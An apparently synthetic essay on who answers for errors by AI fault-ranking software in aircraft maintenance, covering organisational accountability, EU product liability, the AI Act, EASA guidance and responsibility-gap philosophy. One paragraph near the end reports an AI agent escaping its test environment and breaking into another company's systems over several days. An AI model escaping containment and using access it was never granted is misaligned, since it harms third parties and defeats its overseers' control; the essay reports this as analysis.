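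Payment alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because an insurer can settle a claim without any manager explaining why the test was thought good enough.

### What the organisation could have done in the sensor case

Several decisions could have changed the outcome, all of them made before the technician saw the ranking:

- **Adopting the software.** A safety review could have asked how often the first-ranked cause was right and whether the repair records gave wiring faults enough weight. As early as 2002, the UK CAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Maintenance and Inspection* (2002) warned that anyone introducing automation should consider the limitations of the people using it.
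- **Confirming the repair.** The procedure could have required the technician to raise and lower the gear ten times after a third warning, and to record each cycle.
- **Planning the shift.** The organisation could have reserved jacks and hangar space for recurring landing-gear faults, or arranged a spare aircraft for the morning.
- **Checking the diagnosis.** A second technician could have examined the symptom and the aircraft's history before seeing the ranking.

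The confirmation rule shows why a manager is better placed than a technician to make such decisions. If the 80 faults left among the 200 rankings each appear in three gear cycles out of ten, a ten-cycle test would miss only about two of them. If each test took two extra hours, the organisation would spend 400 hours a year to stop about 78 aircraft leaving with a fault, or roughly five hours per aircraft. A manager can compare that time with the cost of repeat repairs and accidents, while a technician with several aircraft to release by morning sees only a two-hour delay.

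The authority's approval of the procedure gives the organisation a partial defence. But under Part-145 the organisation writes its procedures and agrees them with the authority, and it has the repair results that would show whether the procedure works.

### The problem of many hands

Saying that "the organisation decided" can hide the fact that no single person did. One department may have bought the software, another written the test procedure and a third planned the shift, each knowing only part of the situation. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) examines the problem of many hands that Bovens describes. If only individuals are held accountable, some will suffer for outcomes they could not have prevented, while others "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Holding only the organisation accountable treats its members as all equally to blame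 or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Thompson thinks individuals in organisations have fewer good excuses than people suppose. If managers were excused because anyone else in the job would have approved the same procedure, every possible replacement would be excused too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse if the manager should have known that such mistakes were likely. Whoever approved the built-in test needed to foresee only that testing with the gear stationary could miss an intermittent fault, not that a wire would chafe. A planner who says there was no choice may have been unable to hire more people but able to schedule fewer aircraft.

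Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm can exceed what the individuals, taken together, can fairly be blamed for. He proposes naming people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and correct its weaknesses. If they neglect that job, they can fairly be blamed for neglecting it, even when many others contributed to the accident. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation often depend on it. Thompson also warns against simply adding the task to existing job descriptions.

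Part-145 partly does this. Under EASA's guidance, each maintenance function should have one nominated person, whose responsibility "should not be diluted" through layers of management. The person who monitors compliance must be independent of the maintenance functions. But the listed functions, such as procurement, training and staffing, do not include checking whether diagnoses were correct. An organisation could give that job to a named manager who compares the software's rankings with what the repair shops find, sets the confirmation tests and can suspend the software. Without the power to suspend it, the manager could become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

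### Fines and decision-makers

Critics also object that punishing a company often misses the people who made the decision. Shareholders bear much of the cost of a fine, and the manager who cut the night shift may have left years earlier. If the company cuts staff to make up the loss, technicians are harmed too. Thompson agrees that individuals always bear the consequences in the end. He would keep fines because they can still compensate victims and deter companies, but he objects to relying on them alone.

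Naming office-holders makes it easier to hold decision-makers accountable. Under Part-145, an organisation needs the authority's approval to change its accountable manager or other nominated managers, so the authority has some influence over who holds these posts. The authority can also limit, suspend or revoke the organisation's certificate, a penalty that managers would find harder than a fine to treat as a business expense. Hobbs reports a proposal that managers should answer for routine violations, either because they failed to enforce the rule or because they kept an unnecessary one. In one survey he cites, more than 30 per cent of airline maintenance staff said they had skipped a required functional check in the previous year. When a practice is that common, managers who say they did not know about it should have to explain why.

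Holding a named manager accountable is in some tension with just culture. Under EASA's guidance, organisations should investigate how an error happened and avoid concentrating on who was involved. The guidance also protects front-line staff and "other persons" from blame for decisions in keeping with their training and experience. Managers deserve that protection too, so a named manager should have to explain the decision but should not automatically be punished for a bad result. A manager who reviewed the ranking carefully might have a good explanation if the supplier had withheld the ranking's error rates, but a manager who never asked for them would not.

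## The case for holding suppliers and authorities accountable

Suppliers can see failed repairs across organisations and correct the diagnostic software, while a maintenance organisation can usually see only its own failed repairs and can't correct the software. People who want suppliers held accountable argue that whoever designs, trains and updates a diagnostic system should answer for its wrong outputs, and that the authority that lets organisations rely on the system should too.

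### Failure patterns across fleets

Suppose an update lowers the share of correct first-ranked causes from 60 to 50 per cent. A maintenance organisation that compares 100 rankings from before the update with 100 from after it would expect to find 60 correct before and 50 after. Even if the update had changed nothing, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so a manager could easily attribute it to chance. A supplier with 50 such customers can compare 5,000 rankings with 5,000, and a ten-point drop in samples of that size would almost never occur by chance.

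The difference is greater for rare faults. If a particular chafed wire causes one warning in 400, an organisation with 200 rankings a year will see it about once every two years, while the supplier's customers together will see it 25 times a year. In the sensor case, the supplier might have noticed that new sensors often failed to stop intermittent warnings. It could then have moved wiring up the list, or added a note that a test with the gear stationary can't rule out a loose connection.

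This works only if customers report what the repair shops found. A supplier can ask for those results in its contracts, and a supplier that never asks has chosen not to know how often its system is wrong.

Authorities also see what happens across organisations, because they receive incident reports from all of them. They know this kind of software is coming into use. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists troubleshooting support among the uses of AI in aircraft maintenance. But an authority approves the maintenance organisation, and a company that sells ground-based diagnostic software may hold no aviation approval. In that case, the authority can influence the supplier only through the supplier's customers.

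### How the Product Liability Directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear how the rules applied to software. The new directive covers products first sold or put to commercial use in the EU from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 one. A ranking system bought in 2024 would therefore normally fall under the 1985 directive, although later retraining that substantially changed it might bring it under the new one.

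The directive lists software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item, cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so an airline that trained its own ranking system would take on the supplier's liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

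A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after sale. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

One wrong ranking doesn't prove a defect. The system in the sensor case gave wiring a 15 per cent chance. If wiring was the cause in 15 per cent of such cases, the supplier could argue that the system was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The passengers would have a better claim if the training records had undercounted wiring faults, so that the true figure was much higher. They could also object that the screen gave no warning about the limits of the built-in test.

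A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within its control. A supplier that still controls its ranking system therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the system was sound when it was sold.

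Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude it in some cases. The test is objective, so a supplier that never looked at its customers' repair results would probably struggle to use this defence if those results would have revealed the problem.

Passengers have no access to a supplier's training data or error rates. Once they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the supplier must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Courts limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also order the supplier to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is a machine-learning model.

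**Presumptions.** The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, a court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety requirements that exist to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

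None of these clearly fits the sensor case, where the software ran normally. A further rule for complex products might help the passengers more. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The court must also presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the technician would have replaced the sensor even without the ranking.

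Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for losses that result from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or destroyed data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, so an airline can't recover the cost of a damaged aircraft under the directive. An airline or insurer that has compensated passengers may be able to take over their claims. The directive offers little to a technician who loses a job or licence after following a defective ranking, because it doesn't cover that kind of loss.

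If a defective ranking and a careless technician together injure a passenger, the supplier's liability to the passenger stays the same. This matters for the moral crumple zone because the supplier can't reduce what it owes the passenger by blaming the person who signed the release. National law may still let the supplier recover part of the money from the maintenance organisation.

Many passengers may never sue a supplier, because they can claim from the airline under the Montreal Convention without proving any defect. The supplier would then have to explain its ranking only if the airline or its insurer pursued a claim against it.

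### Negligence claims and American law

The directive does not cover claims that someone used an AI system negligently. The European Commission had planned a companion law for these, the AI Liability Directive. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the product liability proposal, that law would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims about AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so an airline that accuses a maintenance organisation of relying too heavily on a ranking has to use the ordinary rules of whichever country's law applies.

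In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. Traditional definitions cover physical goods, but some courts have applied product liability more broadly. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a printed chart for landing approaches was a defective product because of how it presented information. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind a chatbot app to proceed. A court could treat a fault ranking in the same way, but an American claimant would have to argue that software is a product, which EU legislation already establishes.

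American suppliers also have a reason to blame their customers. *AI in aviation*, a commentary from the US law firm MBHB, describes transferring liability to the user as legally advantageous for AI developers. It suggests that causation is hard to show when a system is a "black box", and that a court could find that a reasonable user understood the risks. Under the EU directive, by contrast, the same complexity can help the injured person. The American argument is weaker against passengers than against a maintenance organisation, since passengers never chose to use the software and probably don't know it exists.

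### What the AI Act requires in aviation

Most aviation diagnostic systems do not appear to need CE marking, the manufacturer's mark of conformity with EU rules, under the EU's AI Act. Some suppliers' websites nevertheless suggest that the Act will regulate aviation software directly. *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, a compliance guide from the software vendor iFactory, states that all high-risk aviation AI systems need CE marking before deployment.

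The Act's Annex I lists existing product-safety laws in two sections. High-risk AI systems in products under Section A must meet the Act's own requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Civil aviation is in Section B. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, chiefly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. The aviation entry, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers only the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment, so fault-ranking software for a crewed airliner may not come under Annex I.

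The Act affects the rest of aviation through *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. The July regulation extended the duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. The duty falls on the Commission, so a supplier has nothing to comply with until new aviation rules appear.

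Even then, a diagnostic system may not count as a "safety component". Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under a recital, the provider determines the purpose, and systems meant solely for user assistance or efficiency have no safety function. A supplier could therefore describe its ranking as a way to save technicians time. The second half of the definition limits this argument, because a wrong ranking can endanger people regardless of its stated purpose. Lawyers would still have to decide whether software on a hangar laptop is a component of the aircraft.

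The dates have also changed. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the direct requirements now start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. Compliance guides written before July may give earlier dates. A buyer who sees a claim of AI Act compliance should ask which article the supplier means.

Companies that use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and this duty probably already applies to maintenance organisations. The July amendment adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

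### EASA's proposals and tool qualification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing aviation AI rules in stages. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as a new set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, the agency explains that organisations would have to define a system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and monitor performance in service. Systems in certified environments could not keep learning during operation. Suppliers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process, so investigators could establish which version produced a ranking.

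These specifications are general. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the November proposal was only the first step. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations. EASA's plan for the whole project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists maintenance organisations among those affected and includes the continuing-airworthiness regulation that contains Part-145. The second proposal was due in 2026, but the agency's September list of recent work did not include it.

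In June 2026 the agency also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which is guidance, not law, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation. Fault rankings only assist a person, so they belong at the lowest of the levels that involve a human user, which Issue 02 already covered for machine learning. But Issue 03 also adds symbolic AI, which includes the rule-based expert systems that engineers have long used for fault-finding.

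EASA's most useful idea for maintenance so far may be a principle about tool qualification. Qualifying a tool means showing with evidence that it is reliable enough for a stated use. Developers of aircraft software must already do this when a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the supplier or user should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

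In the sensor case, nobody verified the ranking, because the built-in test checked only the new sensor. Under EASA's principle, the organisation would have needed either a test that checked the diagnosis, such as ten gear cycles, or a qualified ranking.

Qualification could show that the 60 per cent figure is accurate for this type of aircraft and identify faults that the system handles badly, but the technician in this case would still need the gear test. Qualification is more useful where a wrong output gives the technician nothing to check, as when predictive software misses a fault and no technician looks at the part.

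The principle also makes it harder for a supplier to avoid scrutiny by saying that a technician makes the final decision. According to the same paper, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it is also necessary to consider whether the expected human role is realistic. If technicians have no time or data to verify the ranking, an authority should treat it as unverified.

For now this is a position in a conference paper, and maintenance organisations don't have to follow it. Suppliers also lack finished standards. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, reported in June that an international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools was still a draft. ELISA also listed a separate aviation standard on AI, ED-324, for publication at the end of 2026.

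### The FAA's position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also fitting AI into its existing system. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are developing guidance on how established safety principles apply to software that learns from data. The work covers validation, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished systems that have finished training from those that keep learning in use, and favoured starting with lower-risk applications.

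Most of this effort concerns software that manufacturers want to certify as part of an aircraft. American maintenance rules set no accuracy standard for software that suggests repairs. Until the FAA adds one, American regulation puts more of the burden on those who use a ranking than on those who build it.

### Holding an authority to account

An authority that approves a weak procedure has contributed to every repair done under it. EASA's September paper gives authorities a list of questions that could have exposed the weakness in the sensor case, including what decisions a system may influence, whether its test evidence covers unusual conditions, and how the organisation will detect falling performance. It also suggests that authorities start by finding out where organisations already use AI, and an authority that had never asked would find it hard to defend itself.

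Getting compensation from an authority is much harder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected claims that federal officials had been negligent in certifying a Boeing 707 that later caught fire in flight. The court held that the law protects the government's choices about how closely to check manufacturers' work, because otherwise courts would decide how an agency should spend a limited inspection budget.

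That protection doesn't stop a parliament, an auditor or an accident investigator from demanding an explanation, which counts as accountability in Bovens's sense if consequences can follow. It would help if authorities recorded why they accepted a particular use of AI. Inspectors also need expertise and access, since they can't judge a ranking if the supplier won't show them its error rates.

### Local data and misuse

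Suppliers can object that they don't control how customers use their systems. A ranking may be accurate across a fleet but poor at one airline, because that airline has modified its aircraft or keeps bad repair records. Boeing can switch off an obsolete valve alert only for airlines that have reported fitting the new valve.

This objection is fair when the customer has withheld something the supplier needed. It is weaker when the supplier could have expected the problem, since suppliers know that repair records are often incomplete. The system could check incoming data and show lower confidence, or no ranking, when records are missing. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. A maintenance organisation that retrained a ranking on its own records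 could fall under this rule.

Misuse raises a similar question about what the supplier could foresee. If a customer uses a ranking on an aircraft type it was never built for, that is the customer's mistake. But designers have every reason to expect that technicians will replace the first part on the list without checking the others. EASA's paper warns that people may trust AI outputs too much, and under the directive, courts should consider reasonably foreseeable use. A supplier that knows technicians will act on the first line of the screen should design the screen to account for that.

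### Disclaimers and slower adoption

A supplier may also state in its contract that the ranking is only advisory and that the customer must verify every result. Under the directive, no contract term can limit or exclude liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and a supplier with a strong market position might make its customers promise to reimburse any compensation it pays. The passengers would be paid, but the maintenance organisation would bear the cost of a defect it could not have found. A disclaimer looks less convincing if the supplier's advertising promises faster repairs, since full verification takes up much of the time saved.

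The objection that qualification slows adoption is harder to answer. Suppose technicians replace the right part first in 50 per cent of jobs without a ranking and 60 per cent with one. Across 10,000 jobs a year, a one-year delay for qualification means 1,000 extra wrong first repairs. If qualification then improves accuracy by two percentage points, it prevents 200 wrong repairs a year and takes five years to make up the loss. The comparison changes if qualification prevents the dangerous errors, because most wrong first repairs waste a part and a few hours, and only a few put passengers at risk.

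Liability might also make the software less useful. A supplier worried about lawsuits could list ten possible causes instead of three, or send more alerts, to avoid being accused of missing the right one. Technicians would then have more to check and less reason to take each suggestion or alert seriously. Authorities can discourage this by measuring precision as well as missed faults.

EASA asks for more evidence where the risk is greater and lets low-risk uses advance faster. In the Halldale article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position and wants AI in maintenance certified to the same standards as any other aviation system. Such certification seems excessive for a program that translates logbook entries, but reasonable for one whose output determines whether anyone inspects a landing gear.

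A careful supplier could meet all these demands and still be wrong. A supplier that measured its error rate, told its customers the figure and warned them about the built-in test would have to explain the ranking in the sensor case, but it is hard to see what it should have done differently.

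## The claim that some errors leave no one fairly responsible

Suppose everyone in the sensor case had been more careful. The supplier publishes its error rates, the maintenance organisation requires ten gear cycles after a recurring warning, and the technician runs all ten. The chafed wire happens to keep contact each time, so the technician signs off the repair, and a week later the nose gear jams. It is hard to say what anyone did wrong. Even with the ten-cycle test, about two of the organisation's 200 ranked repairs a year would leave the real fault in place.

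Some philosophers think that AI will make "responsibility gaps" common. These are harms for which blame seems due although no person meets the conditions for it, and these philosophers consider them worse than ordinary bad luck. If they are right about diagnostic systems, the technician, the organisation and the supplier could all have an excuse for the same error.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its classic form. It has four main steps:

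1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The user of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual sets out how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
3. A learning machine acts on rules that no one wrote and that may change during use. Its makers can't fully predict what it will do, so no manual can give the user control.
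4. People often can't make up for this by supervising the machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.

It follows that no one is responsible for some harms. Matthias expects people to keep using learning machines anyway, because simpler programs can't do the same work, and concludes that morality and law must address this gap in responsibility.

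The third step describes a gradual loss of control. A rule-based expert system has explicit rules that someone can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and engineers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Systems that use reinforcement learning keep learning by trial and error while they work, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but could not have predicted this failure.

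By this account, the Dash 8's monitoring unit creates no responsibility gap, because engineers chose its limits and can look them up. A ranking that software has learned from thousands of repairs could more plausibly create one. But most of the unpredictability that worries Matthias comes from learning during use, which EASA's proposals would rule out for systems in certified environments.

A footnote in the paper contains a more serious weakness. Matthias considers whether statistics could restore control, for example if 97 per cent of lifts ran within 1 per cent of their best performance, and rejects the idea because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people who make safety decisions rarely have guarantees. A technician who signs after ten clean gear cycles accepts roughly a 2 per cent chance that the fault is still there, and can use that figure to defend either signing or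 running more cycles. If control required certainty, nobody would have been responsible for a repair before computers either. Control must therefore require less than certainty, and a reliable error rate can provide much of what it requires.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, as in aviation, but Matthias rejects this "trivial solution" because the program is meant for places that have no expert. That objection does not apply to a hangar, which has an expert.

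### Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In this example nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates and rejects them all:

- The programmers are not negligent if they disclosed the risk. They also can't control what the machine decides from its own experience, just as parents can't control children who have left home.
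- The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed off target, but it would be unfair to extend this to a weapon that really chooses its own targets.
- The machine can't be a fair target of punishment unless it can suffer, in a sense that would move people to sympathy.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

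This argument requires more than unpredictability. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that nobody could reliably predict its actions, the comparison with artillery might hold, and the officer would be responsible. A fault ranking is unpredictable in just this limited way. Sparrow also accepts that, for now, the problem doesn't arise if a human has to approve each attack.

However, the same paper raises a doubt that applies to technicians. A fighter pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire, yet rely on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong, and leaves the question open. The pilot has seconds to decide and may have no other information. A technician with jacks and a free night is in a much better position, but one who must release four aircraft by morning is in a position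 closer to the pilot's.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that as robots take on more work and cause more harm, people will often want someone punished when nobody deserves it. He calls this the retribution gap. He cites experiments and ethnographic evidence that people who see a wrong tend to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, and will punish that person even at a loss to themselves. Robots can't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, because this kind of blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A large team whose product later learned something unexpected may be guilty of none of these. One of Danaher's concerns is that people will find a scapegoat, but unlike Sparrow, he does not object to the machines themselves.

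Danaher finds no retribution gap where a robot is little more than a tool under human control, so a ranking on a laptop should not create one. But the mismatch he describes can occur without a robot. The injured passengers in the sensor case may well want someone punished, but a technician who followed an approved procedure was at most careless, not grossly negligent. Just-culture policies set almost the same threshold for punishment. Anyone punished anyway will probably be the person who signed the release, so the retribution gap helps to explain how a technician ends up in a moral crumple zone.

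*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply to Danaher, argues that the intuitions behind retribution are unreliable, so they can't justify punishing someone when no one is clearly to blame. That may be right, but passengers and prosecutors would still have those intuitions after an accident.

### Four gaps in the sensor case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of four responsibility gaps. They add that machines that do not learn can also cause such gaps, because the problem of many hands can produce them in any large organisation.

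In a culpability gap, the kind of gap Matthias had in mind, someone has been wrongfully harmed but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The original sensor case probably doesn't contain one, because some blame can fairly be assigned to the technician, to whoever approved a test with the gear stationary, and perhaps to the supplier. In the more careful version of the case, everyone has an excuse, but it is doubtful that anyone wronged the passengers.

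A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their decisions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. The technician would have the same difficulty if an investigator asked why wiring came third on the list. The supplier's engineers might not know either, and companies often keep their systems closed to outsiders for commercial reasons. The technician could still explain why they trusted the ranking and what they tested, which matters more for judging the release. The gap would be more serious if their employer had trained them only to work down the list.

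Public accountability gaps can arise when a public agency adopts software, because some of its discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and face little public scrutiny. The aviation authority in the sensor case did not use the ranking itself, but it approved procedures that never mentioned it. If a parliamentary committee asked why the ranking was acceptable, the authority would have to admit that it had not considered the question. The authority's omission causes this gap, which would exist even if the ranking were a simple table of past repairs.

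The last gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realise that they have this duty, or may know it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Both seem likely in the sensor case. The maintenance manager may believe that the supplier is checking the ranking's accuracy, while the supplier assumes that technicians verify every result. The technician may know that a third warning deserves a better test, but not feel able to hold up the morning departure. Of the four gaps, this one fits the original sensor case best. The manager and the supplier still have no excuse, because either could have closed the gap by asking the other who was checking the ranking.

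### The denials

Sparrow does not extend the argument about weapons to software that gives medical advice. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, point out that medicine has always involved uncertainty. A doctor can't know whether a cancer will respond to a drug. If the patient dies, people judge the doctor on whether the information available at the time justified the choice, and they can judge a decision to rely on an AI system in the same way.

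Sparrow and Hatherley then divide responsibility much as they would for any complex technology. Designers are responsible for how the system is built and how well it performs. The doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output. Sometimes a patient is harmed even though all of them met their obligations, as when someone has an allergic reaction that nobody could have anticipated. Sparrow and Hatherley regard this as harm without wrongdoing, not as a responsibility gap. A gap would require a machine with enough agency to be a candidate for moral responsibility itself. They wrote before AI agents could work alone for days, but their argument still applies to a ranked list of parts, which has no more agency than a drug.

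This division transfers easily to maintenance, where the supplier corresponds to the designer, the maintenance organisation to the hospital and the technician to the doctor. In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini suggests that discussion of responsibility gaps in medicine reveals obligations that professionals already had before AI. Similarly, technicians needed good grounds for releasing equipment to service long before software ranked faults.

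The comparison with drugs is less reassuring when it comes to the evidence available to the user. Regulators generally require trials before a drug goes on sale, so a doctor can look up how often it fails. A technician may have no figure for how often the system's first-ranked cause is wrong. Without that figure, it is harder to judge whether the technician was reasonable to rely on the ranking, but easier to criticise the supplier and the maintenance organisation, because they could have found it out.

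In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no such control. A maintenance manager is in a similar position to a commander. The manager doesn't choose the order of any particular list, but decides which jobs technicians may use the ranking for, what test must follow, and when to switch the ranking off.

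In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard instead describes moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices, so there is no single test that everyone involved might fail. For example, people can ask someone to justify an action without wanting to penalise them. On this view, a technician who doesn't deserve a penalty may still owe the passengers an explanation. Tigard thinks these practices can also extend to machines. This extension is less convincing for accident victims, since an injured passenger who wants to know who wronged them will gain little from hearing that engineers have retrained the software.

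Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that the pessimists still have to explain exactly when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. One common worry is that designers and operators who expect to escape blame may take less care. In aviation, however, they would still face insurers, customers and licensing authorities.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense, just as a calamity that bothers no one would not be a calamity. The disagreement is partly about what "responsibility gap" means. If it means that blame is due but missing, Champagne is right that it must be a problem, but this doesn't show that such gaps exist. In the careful version of the sensor case, the passengers are owed treatment, compensation and an explanation, but it is not obvious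 that they are also owed somebody to blame.

Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI may leave some harms with no culprit but deny that this is new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as was technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets technical experts set the standard by which others will judge them. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion of what was reasonable. In maintenance too, if only the supplier and the maintenance organisation decide that two missed faults a year are acceptable, they can too easily conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

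Other philosophers would replace the idea of a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that every supposed gap is either a blameless harm or one for which designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a lack of control that leaves a machine unacceptably risky. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

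This distinction is useful in a hangar because the two problems need different solutions. Better records would have shown how thoroughly the maintenance organisation tested the Dash 8's gear. Record-keeping will not solve the problem of a technician who has to sign for a landing gear without access to jacks, because that is a problem of control.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable tool

Even if nobody can predict what a machine will do, somebody decided to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider the same claim more controversial for developers, who have less say in the decision. Such blame could meet even Zimmerman's strict condition if the manager realised at the time that the decision was wrong.

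In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) applies similar reasoning to a system much more autonomous than a fault ranking. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at the AI company OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each step, so this looks like the kind of case Matthias predicted, but DeBardeleben traces the episode to human choices. OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. People have even more influence over the results of a fault ranking, which has no effect until a technician acts on it.

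A manager can be responsible for adopting a tool without being to blame for everything that follows. Managers who adopt a ranking know that some first repairs will still be wrong, but the decision may be good if fewer are wrong than before. To blame the manager for a particular accident, an investigator would have to show that the decision was unreasonable, perhaps because no suitable test followed the repair. This argument also has little bearing on technicians, who seldom choose the software.

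### When the software advises and a person acts

The first step of Matthias's argument still holds for advisory software, because a technician with no control over a result should not be blamed for it. The third step holds in part, because no one wrote the rules behind the ranking and no one could have predicted that it would put the sensor first that night. But the technician saw the list before touching the aircraft. Unpredictability is most dangerous when an output takes effect before anyone can examine it, and a recommendation on a screen has no effect until somebody follows it.

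The fourth step, about supervision, fails whenever a qualified person has the time, data and equipment to test the diagnosis. If the technician lacks these, the human check is only nominal, and the case for a responsibility gap is stronger. Even then, whoever decided how many aircraft the technician had to release that night may bear some responsibility.

Missed faults are harder to deal with because a technician has nothing to check or sign. If the airline has dropped a routine inspection because it expects the software to warn of trouble, a missing alert has much the same effect as deciding to leave the part alone. This is the closest fault-finding comes to the machines Matthias describes. But people chose to drop the inspection, and others approved the change. If they had good evidence that the software would catch nearly all such faults, the one it missed is comparable to the allergic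 reaction. Without such evidence, they are to blame for removing the inspection.

### Explaining and paying without blame

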